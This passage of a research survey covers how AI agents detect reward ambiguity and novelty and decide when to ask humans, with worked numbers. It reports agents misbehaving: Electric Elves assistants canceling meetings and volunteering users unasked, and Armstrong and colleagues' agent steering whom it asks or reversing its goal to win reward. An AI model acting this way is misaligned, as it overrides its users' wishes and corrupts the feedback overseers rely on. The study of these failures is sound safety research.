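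Each method produces an interval around the score, and *RewardUQ* treats a preference as uncertain when the intervals for two replies overlap. This can cause false alarms. Suppose two routes cross the same strip of red ground and one is a minute faster. Every hypothesis prefers the faster route, but the two intervals overlap almost completely because both include the same uncertainty about the ground. The agent can avoid this by comparing the two routes' scores under each hypothesis.

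The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small scoring networks beat it when both were trained on one of the three datasets. Both methods did considerably better when they started from a language model that developers had already trained to score replies. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

Ensembles of large models take a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues instead train one model to predict a range of possible ratings for each reply, divided into equally probable bands. They then use ratings held back from training to work out how many neighboring bands to combine into an interval that contains the true rating at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A wide interval suggests that the score is unreliable. They report better-calibrated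 reward models and less exploitation of the models' errors on three datasets.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over many replies, and only if new replies come from the same range as the held-back ones. An unfamiliar situation breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies when the agent may most need to ask. A wide interval is also ambiguous, because people may rate a familiar kind of reply very differently.

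Other methods combine several scores into one cautious score. Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are versions of a single formula, -b · log E[exp(-r/b)], where r is the reward, E is the average over hypotheses and b sets the caution. For crossing the red ground, a very large b gives the mean score of -1.6, and a b close to zero gives the worst score of -46. The third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, matches the formula when scores follow a bell curve. The red-ground scores don't follow one, so at b = 1 the full formula gives -43.7 while the variance rule gives about -112, far below what any hypothesis predicts. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few members provide too little information about the shape of the distribution.

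A single cautious score can guide an agent's choice of action, but the agent can't tell from that score whether to ask. Crossing might score -20 because every hypothesis rates it badly, so there is nothing to ask, or because one hypothesis rates it far below the others, so an answer could change the robot's route.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends comparisons between replies to a stronger, more expensive language model when the reward model is uncertain, and leaves the rest to the reward model. At the same cost, this worked significantly better than sending comparisons at random, so the uncertainty helped identify where a second opinion was useful. The stronger model may judge replies more accurately, but it has no access to an individual user's unstated wishes.

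## How can an agent tell that a situation is new?

Even an agent with a single reward hypothesis can check whether a situation is new, because this requires only training data. An out-of-distribution detector compares the current situation with that data and computes a score, which should be higher for less familiar situations. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

### What detectors compute

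The simplest detectors describe each situation by a list of numbers, often taken from inside a trained network, and measure how far that list is from the lists in training. One common score, based on *Mahalanobis distance*, is (x - μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x - μ), where x is the current list, μ is the training average, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose a delivery robot's motor usually draws more power on steeper slopes, with a correlation of 0.9. If the slope and the power are both two standard deviations above average, the score is 4.2. If the slope is two above and the power two below, the score is 80, although each reading is just as unusual by itself.

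Other detectors learn a boundary around the training data. Deep SVDD, one of the methods tested in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), trains a network to map familiar situations into the smallest possible sphere. Anything that lands outside the sphere counts as new. *Random network distillation* detects new situations with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The second network hasn't been trained on unfamiliar situations, so its outputs there tend to differ more from those of the fixed network.

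A detector can also treat a large error as a sign that a situation is new. An *autoencoder* compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. However, a capable autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well. Alternatively, a model can predict what will follow an action, and the detector can compare the prediction with what happens. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) takes this approach and derives the error threshold from the model's own predictions, so nobody has to set it by hand. Prediction error can expose a slippery surface that looks ordinary, but only after the robot has acted, so a robot that relied on it to detect the red ground would already have left tracks there.

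*Likelihood* methods estimate how probable the current situation is, given the training data. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds the bumps together. The score is the negative logarithm of the total, so rare situations get high scores. This takes a lot of computation when each situation consists of many numbers. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to convert familiar observations into what looks like ordinary random noise. An observation that converts into noise far from the center is probably unfamiliar.

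Finally, a detector can measure how uncertain the agent is about its own choice of action, for example by how far the most probable action leads the second. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the lead is 0.84. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is only 0.05, so the agent is less certain. This is a less direct sign of novelty, because equally good actions can cause uncertainty in a familiar place, as in Bajgar and colleagues' jail cell. The agent may also be confident about the wrong action in a new place.

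### Setting the threshold

Developers usually run the detector on familiar data that it didn't train on and set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, uses the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on familiar data. About 1% of ordinary moments will then score above the threshold.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise about six false alarms a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. The alarms come in bursts because successive camera images look alike. The robot might raise 60 in one minute, when sunlight hits the lens, and none in the next nine. To get only one false alarm per shift, developers would have to set the threshold at about the 99.9997th percentile. They would need far more than one shift of familiar data to estimate that percentile, and the higher threshold would miss more of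 the situations that really are new.

An agent can add up the scores from its last several decisions so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that this greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

Developers can also use *conformal prediction* to limit false alarms over a whole run of a task. In its simplest form, they record the highest score from each of several successful runs and set the threshold from those maxima. With 50 runs and a 10% limit, they multiply 51 by 0.9, round up to 46, and use the 46th-lowest maximum. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 10% chance of raising any false alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors robots that follow written instructions, has a nominal target of 5%.

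This guarantee doesn't cover how many problems the detector will miss. Like Pan and colleagues' intervals, it also holds only for data similar to those used to set the threshold. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors under unfamiliar conditions. In one test, a robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and gray ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers point out that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so an alarm may have been reasonable. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs from the new conditions helped, but developers can collect those runs only once they know what the new conditions are.

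### New situations and unclear rewards

Novelty and reward ambiguity are separate properties, so there are four possible combinations:

| | What people want is clear | What people want is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | A gravel path that the robot used every day in training | A laptop that was present in every demonstration while the teacher attended to other things |
| **New situation** | Freshly repainted walls in the depot | The strip of red ground |

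A novelty detector can tell which row a situation belongs in, and disagreement between reward hypotheses shows which column. An agent that used only a novelty detector would ask about the repainted walls but not about the laptop.

Some situations are hard to classify as new or familiar because they combine familiar things in a new way. Suppose the delivery robot has often passed traffic cones stacked in its depot, and then finds one standing in the middle of a pavement, where somebody may have put it to keep traffic off. A detector that checks objects one at a time will recognize the cone and the pavement, but one that checks the whole scene may detect that the combination is new.

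The same can happen with instructions. *OGAM* reports that four robot policies achieved the original goals in 48–92% of episodes when people reworded familiar instructions. None completed any of 24 feasible instructions that a testing program generated by making new combinations.

Harmless novelty is common in real workplaces. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, mention a fly landing on a table and a person walking past in the background. When they counted such events as normal on a soldering task, the share of normal moments that their detector correctly did not flag fell by 23%. They then added a model that processes images and text. It compares the current scene with a normal one and uses a description of the task to judge whether the difference threatens the task. The combined system caught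 85.8% of failures and correctly did not flag 74.8% of the other moments. However, this filter depends on somebody having described what counts as a failure. It could dismiss the fly, but it could not determine whether a garden's owner minds tire tracks if the description doesn't mention them.

### Why check for novelty as well as disagreement?

A novelty detector can raise an alarm when the agent's set of hypotheses is too narrow. Suppose the robot has three reward hypotheses that disagree about grass but all give any hard surface a score of zero. All three agree on the red ground, so a trigger based on disagreement sends no query. A novelty detector may still fire because it compares the ground with the training data, not the hypotheses with each other. The alarm doesn't show what people want, but it gives the robot a reason to doubt all three hypotheses.

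This protection is weaker if the detector and the hypotheses depend on the same perception software. Römer and colleagues' novelty detector uses the numbers that the robot's policy extracts from its camera images. This makes it more sensitive to differences that could affect the robot's actions. But if the software produces the same numbers for red ground and gravel, the detector will miss the difference, as the reward hypotheses do.

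An agent can combine the two signals by asking when either one fires or only when both do. Consider 10,000 decisions, of which 100 call for a question. Suppose the novelty signal catches 80% of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest, while the disagreement signal catches 70% and raises a false alarm on 4%. If the signals make independent errors, the results are:

| Ask when | Questions missed | Unnecessary questions |
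|---|---|---|
| Novelty fires | 20 | 495 |
| Disagreement fires | 30 | 396 |
| Either fires | 6 | 871 |
| Both fire | 44 | 20 |

In practice, the two signals often rise together, which reduces the difference between asking when either is high and asking only when both are. Requiring both prevents questions about repainted walls, but it also means that novelty detection can't help when every hypothesis is wrong in the same way.

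A ranked score is more flexible. The agent converts each signal to a percentile on familiar data, combines the two percentiles, and asks about the situations with the highest scores. An agent with a query budget can lower the cutoff when it has questions to spare. The ranking depends on how the percentiles are combined. If one situation is at the 99.9th percentile for novelty and the 50th for disagreement, and another is at the 90th for both, averaging ranks the second higher, at 90 against about 75, so the agent may never ask about the more unusual one. Ranking by the larger percentile reverses the order and works like asking when either signal is high, while ranking by the smaller one works like asking only when both are high. Weighting the signals gives results in between, but to choose good weights, developers need examples of situations where the agent should ask.

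Römer and colleagues compared "either" and "both" in five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. They wanted to predict whether the robot would fail, and they combined novelty with uncertainty about the robot's actions instead of disagreement about rewards. With thresholds that varied during the task, requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Accepting either signal caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. With a constant threshold, "both" caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs, while "either" caught 93% and raised false alarms in 57%. They prefer "both" for general use but suggest "either" where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

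### How well do detectors work for acting agents?

Many benchmarks for novelty detection use still images. But an agent's situation also depends on its earlier actions, and a fault may show up only in how one moment leads to the next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs, then faced runs with one of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, that began a third of the way through.

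Their main measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the nine faults for six of the detectors. The false-alarm rate is for a threshold that catches 95% of faulty moments. The delay uses each detector's own threshold, and the maximum of 334 steps means that no alarm came before the run ended.

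| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a short time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next state | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

Prediction error separated faulty from normal moments best but was the slowest of the eight measures to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score from normal data, and many faulty moments scored above their normal counterparts without reaching that level. A good AUROC therefore doesn't mean an agent will ask in time.

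Results also varied between faults. The best detector for sensor noise had an AUROC of 0.999. When the sensors reported where the spacecraft had been several steps earlier, the best AUROC was 0.697, because each reported position was normal on its own. The hardest fault to detect changed the spacecraft's movement only when its main engine fired, and no detector did better than 0.636.

A fair test compares faulty moments with normal ones from the same point in a run, because some scores rise toward the end of any run, even without a fault. Comparing late faulty moments with early normal ones makes a detector look better than it is. One detector, which measured how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, scored 0.901 that way, but only 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared moments from the same point in a run. All these results come from one simulated task and one trained policy.

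In tests on real robots, how well a detector works also depends on the task. Rolland and colleagues recorded ten household and industrial tasks, such as making coffee and sorting screws, and included both harmless surprises and real mistakes. Their distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.705, while an autoencoder had 0.499, which is no better than guessing. On a separate soldering task, their detector reached 0.867 and the autoencoder 0.811. Rolland and colleagues also note that harmless variation can set off their detector if the demonstrations aren't diverse enough.

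These benchmarks measure whether a detector notices a fault or a surprise. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues instead measured whether an agent benefits from handing control to an expert, after subtracting a penalty for the expert's help. They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agents had access to the expert only during testing, when the tasks also differed from those in training. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

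Scores based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues suggest that these simpler scores are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how its surroundings look. They also trained some policies with access to the test tasks and the expert, which a real agent wouldn't have. Choosing among these policies improved results substantially in 10 environments, so much of the shortfall came from the other methods' limited rules for handing over control. The experts were programs that were better at the task than the agent, and each use carried a fixed penalty. The tests therefore measure when an agent needs more skill, which may not be when it needs to know what a person wants.

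## When is a question worth asking?

An agent that detects reward ambiguity or novelty still has to decide whether to interrupt somebody. Decision theory has a measure for this, the *value of information*, which is how much an agent's expected score rises if it learns something before it chooses. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's work of 1959 for the version measured in money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's of 1961 for the version measured in utility, a general score for outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

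1. Find the best action under the current probabilities and note its expected score.
2. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the best action again.
3. Average the scores from step 2, weighting each by the probability of that answer.
4. Subtract the score from step 1.

The expected benefit of a question is zero when no answer would change the agent's action. Otherwise it is positive, and the agent should ask if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the person's effort and the delay.

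### What a question about the red ground is worth

In the original red-ground example, crossing scores 4 if the ground is harmless, 2 if it is mildly bad and -46 if it is ruinous. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected score is -1.6, so a robot that can't ask should take the detour, which scores 0. If a groundskeeper can tell the robot which hypothesis is true, it will cross unless the ground is ruinous, for an expected score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.0. The question is worth 3.0 units because the robot would expect to score 0 without asking.

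The table repeats the calculation for a robot that rates the ruinous hypothesis at 0.01, and for one that lacks it altogether.

| Probability of harmless, mildly bad, ruinous | Score of crossing | Best score without asking | Score with a perfect answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | -1.6 | 0 (detour) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.65, 0.34, 0.01 | 2.82 | 2.82 (cross) | 3.28 | 0.46 |
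| 2/3, 1/3, none | 3.33 | 3.33 (cross) | 3.33 | 0 |

Suppose asking a question lowers the robot's score by 1 and the probabilities in the top row are correct. A robot that uses the middle row will value the question at 0.46 and cross without asking. Under the correct probabilities, crossing has an expected score of -1.6 and an informed choice has an expected score of 3.0, so the answer would have been worth 4.6, ten times the robot's estimate. A robot that underestimates the probability of a rare bad case is more likely to cause the damage and less likely to ask the question that would have revealed its mistake. If its hypotheses don't include the ruinous case at all, it will see no value in the question and won't ask, however small the penalty for asking.

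*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that calibrated probabilities are key to good decisions by language-model agents that must weigh the value of more information against the effort of getting it. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. But an agent has few past cases to calibrate on when a situation is new.

The wording of a question also affects its value. "Would tracks ruin this ground?" is worth the full 3.0, because the robot would cross whether the ground is harmless or mildly bad. "Is this ground harmless?" is worth only 2.4, because a "no" could mean mildly bad or ruinous, and the robot would have to take the detour. Mistaken answers also reduce a question's value. If the groundskeeper answers the question about ruin correctly 90% of the time, its value falls from 3.0 to 2.24.

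### The price of a delay

Suppose the robot loses 0.01 units for each second it waits, and the effort the groundskeeper spends reading its message counts as a loss of 0.5 units. If the reply takes two minutes, the total loss is 1.7 units, which is less than 3.0, so the robot should ask. Asking is worthwhile as long as the reply takes less than 250 seconds.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot has stopped on a cycle path, where each second brings a 0.1% chance of a collision that would cost 20 units. The chance of a collision during a two-minute wait is about 11%, which adds about 2.3 units to the expected cost of asking. The robot should therefore take the detour without asking. It could also move somewhere safer and ask from there.

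Some decisions have a deadline. If the robot must choose within 20 seconds and replies take a minute on average, an answer arrives in time only about 28% of the time, assuming a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment of the wait. The question is then worth at most 0.85 units. Replies take longer when many machines share a few supervisors, so a question that is worth asking on a quiet morning may not be at rush hour.

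### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned this kind of calculation into a simple rule for office software. His program, LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could create an appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing. Each option has one score if the user wants an appointment and another if not. With invented scores:

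| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, creating one has an expected score of p, asking has 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 - 0.8p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 78%, and creating the appointment is best above 78%. LookOut only had to compare p with the two thresholds.

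The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an interruption lowers the value of asking by another 0.2, asking is never better than both alternatives. The program should then create the appointment when p is above 56% and otherwise do nothing. Horvitz also found that users spent longer on long messages before they wanted their calendar, so LookOut waited longer before interrupting them. If the user didn't reply, it withdrew the question after a time that depended on p.

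### Handing over a decision and taking it back

LookOut worked for one person, and an unanswered question did little harm. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe their Electric Elves project, in which software assistants worked for a whole research group. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. An early version learned from its user's past responses which decisions to hand over to the user. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

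The researchers added a five-minute limit on replies, after which each user's Friday agent decided for itself. One agent then canceled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a plan for what happens after it asks. They call this a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that pass the decision to somebody or buy more time. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. D stands for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the expected score of H(T)A is

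∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H - W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A - W(T)]

Q_H is the expected quality of the human's decision, Q_A is the expected quality of the agent's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t. p(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and S(T) is the probability that none has arrived by T. The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the remaining term covers what happens when the agent has to decide.

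Users answered a message on their workstation in five minutes on average, but took about an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 units and Friday's is worth 4. At the workstation, replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so waiting gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units per minute. On the handheld, it gains 0.1. If waiting also loses a steady 0.5 units per minute, Friday should wait as long as it takes for a user at the workstation, but decide for itself if the user has only the handheld. If the loss per minute instead starts at zero and rises by 0.1 every minute, Friday should take the decision back after 12 minutes at the workstation and after one minute on the handheld, so a five-minute limit would be too short for the first and too long for the second.

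Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should eventually take a decision back from a human if the expected loss from waiting longer comes to exceed the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. They also prove that postponing the decision helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, because extra time rarely produces an answer from someone unreachable and isn't needed for someone about to reply. Finally, they show that no strategy is best in every situation, since for any number of postponements there is some situation in which exactly that number is optimal.

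The final version of Friday planned its strategy from estimates of these harms and probabilities. Scerri and colleagues report that it made many thousands of such decisions over several months and that they were consistently sensible. But the agents handled only a few kinds of decision, for colleagues whose habits the researchers could measure. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still lists response delays and transfers of control among the challenges for today's AI agents. These agents also have to allow for uncertain results from their software tools, and for actions already under way when they ask.

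### Spending a limited number of questions

Developers can limit an agent's questions in three ways. A fixed number caps the total work for the person who answers. A fixed rate, such as one question per 50 deliveries, spreads the work out, but a delivery robot may use up its questions on repainted walls in an ordinary week and have too few the day after a flood. A penalty for each question lets the number vary with need, because the agent asks whenever the question is worth more than the penalty. However, someone must express the person's time in the same units as the reward.

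An agent with a fixed number of questions shouldn't necessarily use one at the first doubtful moment, because the question may be more useful later. Suppose a robot can ask one question a day and will meet ten doubtful situations. In each situation, the value of asking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 units, and the robot learns that value only when the situation arises. If it always asks in the first situation, it gains 1.5 units on average. It does best by asking only when the value is higher than the expected gain from saving the question. That cutoff is 2.55 in the first situation and falls to 1.5 in the ninth. In the tenth, the robot should ask whatever the value is. This rule gains 2.58 units on average, but it requires a good forecast of how many doubtful situations lie ahead, which a robot in an unfamiliar district may not have.

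*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a method that subtracts a penalty for each question. The model lists what the user might want, assigns a probability to each possibility, and predicts how the user would answer each candidate question. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the penalty, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty. In one task, the model earned 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for identifying a patient's disease, a difference in stakes that a rule based only on confidence would ignore.

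Across four tasks and several penalties for asking, this method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives, which Dong and colleagues had tuned for each task, included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The probabilities also come from the language model, so if it underestimates how likely a bad case is, this method too would ask fewer questions.

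A robot that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are valuable together. Suppose a shortcut crosses red ground and then goes through a private gate. It scores 4 units more than the longer route if people allow both, but 10 less if they object to either, and each permission has an independent 50% chance. Even with one permission, the shortcut is expected to score 3 units less, so the robot would take the longer route anyway and neither question is worth anything alone. Asking both is worth 1 unit, because there is a 25% chance of gaining 4.

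Tang, Fan and colleagues (*From Questions to Decisions*, 2026) measured this effect in planning tasks where some facts are missing from the agent's records. They score each fact from 0 to 1 by how much the safest plan could still lose if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true. In a task with two vehicles, the score for a 25-minute limit on each ride rose from 0 when the agent knew only the records to 0.141 when it also knew all the other missing facts. The score for one vehicle's early return time fell from 0.353 to 0.007. The four current language models they tested distinguished poorly between useful and useless facts, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

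### Asking which side effects people allow

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can choose what to ask when it has no probabilities to work with. A simulated robot in the paper has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows it is allowed to change some things, such as its own position, but doesn't know whether the user minds a dirty carpet. It treats any change it is unsure about as forbidden until the user permits it.

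The robot first works out which permissions could matter. It plans the best route if the user permits everything, notes what that route would change, then plans again with those changes forbidden, and so on. In the example, the carpet, one door and two boxes matter, but another door and another box don't because no best route would touch them.

The robot can send the user one query, about at most k of the relevant things. To judge a query, it considers every combination of permissions the user might grant. For each combination, it calculates how much worse its best route would be after this query than after a different query of the same size. The largest difference is the query's *maximum regret*, and the robot sends the query with the smallest maximum regret.

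In an example with invented numbers, the robot can ask about two of three carpets. One route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and saves 10 minutes, another crosses only carpet 3 and saves 9, and a third crosses only carpet 1 and saves 8.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | The user permits only carpet 3 | 9 minutes |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | The user permits only carpets 1 and 2 | 10 minutes |
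| Carpets 1 and 3 | The user permits only carpets 1 and 2 | 2 minutes |

Asking about carpets 1 and 3 gives the best protection against a bad outcome, even though carpets 1 and 2 lie on the fastest route. The method doesn't use probabilities, so underestimating the chance of a rare case can't cause it to skip a question.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It always found the query with the smallest maximum regret, and did so faster than a program that checked every possible query. A simpler method, which added carpets to the query one at a time, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few. The original method's advantage over the simpler one was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the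 same researchers consider a robot that starts with no known safe route and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

The robot in these studies has a complete list of the things it might change and knows how each action affects them. However, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that deployed agents often have no prior knowledge of their side effects. For example, a robot can't ask whether wheel marks on clay matter if it doesn't track whether its wheels leave them.

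### Using an answer again

An answer is worth more if it also applies to later decisions. If the delivery robot will pass the same court 100 times and get no other feedback, a lasting answer is worth 300 units instead of 3. Even the robot that gives the ruinous hypothesis a probability of 0.01 would value that answer at 46 units and would probably ask. Reuse can therefore make up for giving a hypothesis too little probability, but not for leaving it out, because the robot would then value the answer at zero on every pass.

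An answer about one thing can also apply to similar things. Zhang, Durfee and Singh mostly assume that permissions are independent of each other, but note that if the same rule applies to every box, the robot needs to ask about only one.

An earlier answer may not apply to a new case that differs in a way the agent doesn't detect. A groundskeeper may say that the court is harmless because it is dry, and the robot may return after rain. Crossing gains 4 units if the earlier answer still holds and loses 46 if the ground is now ruinous. The robot should stop relying on the answer once the chance of ruinous ground exceeds 8%, and it may need to ask again well before that.

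An agent deployed in Electric Elves canceled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from earlier examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Mirsky and colleagues write that a personal assistant has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. "No meetings on Friday" could be either. An agent can reduce the risk of overgeneralizing by storing the circumstances with each answer, or by asking how broadly the answer applies while it still has the person's attention.

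### Choosing whom to ask

So far, we have treated an answer as evidence about what people want, and assumed that the agent's choice of question can't change what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when an agent instead treats the answer as settling its reward function, and can choose whom to ask.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is easier and earns 10 units, while success as a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest score will ask the mother, and so effectively chooses the goal. Even if asking the mother loses the child one unit whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 9 units is more than the 1 from asking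 the father.

Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent on a small grid where it could ask a mother or father which career was right, banker or doctor. The mother's opinion counted as correct, and the agent lost 0.1 points with each step. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to her and back before collecting the banker's reward, although it could already predict her answer. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the reward would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it collected the banker's reward, for an expected score of 4.9. By the mother's standard it scored -0.1, when collecting the doctor's reward would have scored 0.9.

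Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the reward function the agent learns is the same on average whatever the agent does. This rules out choosing which parent to ask based on the expected answer, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

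A stricter condition does rule this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, so an answer can reveal the right goal but not create it. The parents meet this condition if they always agree. A delivery robot meets it by treating replies as evidence about how much tracks would harm the red ground. If its supervisor approves every request, a "yes" contains no information, so the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the robot should still take the detour or ask the groundskeeper.

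Developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default plan. In the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother, so the agent gained nothing by avoiding her or by asking the father instead. But developers have to specify the default and what an answer means rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. So developers who want to correct the learning process during use have to accept some risk that the agent will steer the people it asks.

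## How many questions does safe operation need?

If a delivery robot ruins a clay court, driving carefully afterward won't repair it. Several researchers have tried to prove how well an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes if it can call on a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that chooses the action when the agent asks. They have also proved limits on how often the agent has to ask.

### Why trial and error isn't enough

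Under most guarantees in learning theory, an agent's average regret (its loss per decision compared with a good policy) approaches zero over time. A robot that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions and loses one unit each time has an average regret of 0.001. That's a good result if each mistake affects only one decision. But if a mistake destroys the robot, the robot also loses everything it would have earned later.

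Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, the first action earns a reward of 1 per step, and the second leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it's in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both.

Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the agent regularly returns to its starting point. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent already in a trap has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

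Kosoy instead lets the agent hand a decision to an advisor who never enters traps and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It samples one and follows the best policy for it, but hands over the decision if any remaining hypothesis implies the advisor would never take the planned action. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the upper bound on its total regret grows 1,000-fold, but the typical number of handovers grows only about tenfold. However, the proof requires a finite number of possible states, and a robot with a camera may never see the same image twice.

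### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the requirement of finitely many states. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and μₜ as the chance of avoiding one at step t if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, it falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps and 0.005% over 10,000. A 99% chance over 1,000 steps requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Limiting the error rate per task, as conformal prediction does, doesn't stop the risk from accumulating.

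Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. The aim is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. An agent built for a longer run therefore has to be more careful at every step. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

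To use an answer again, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

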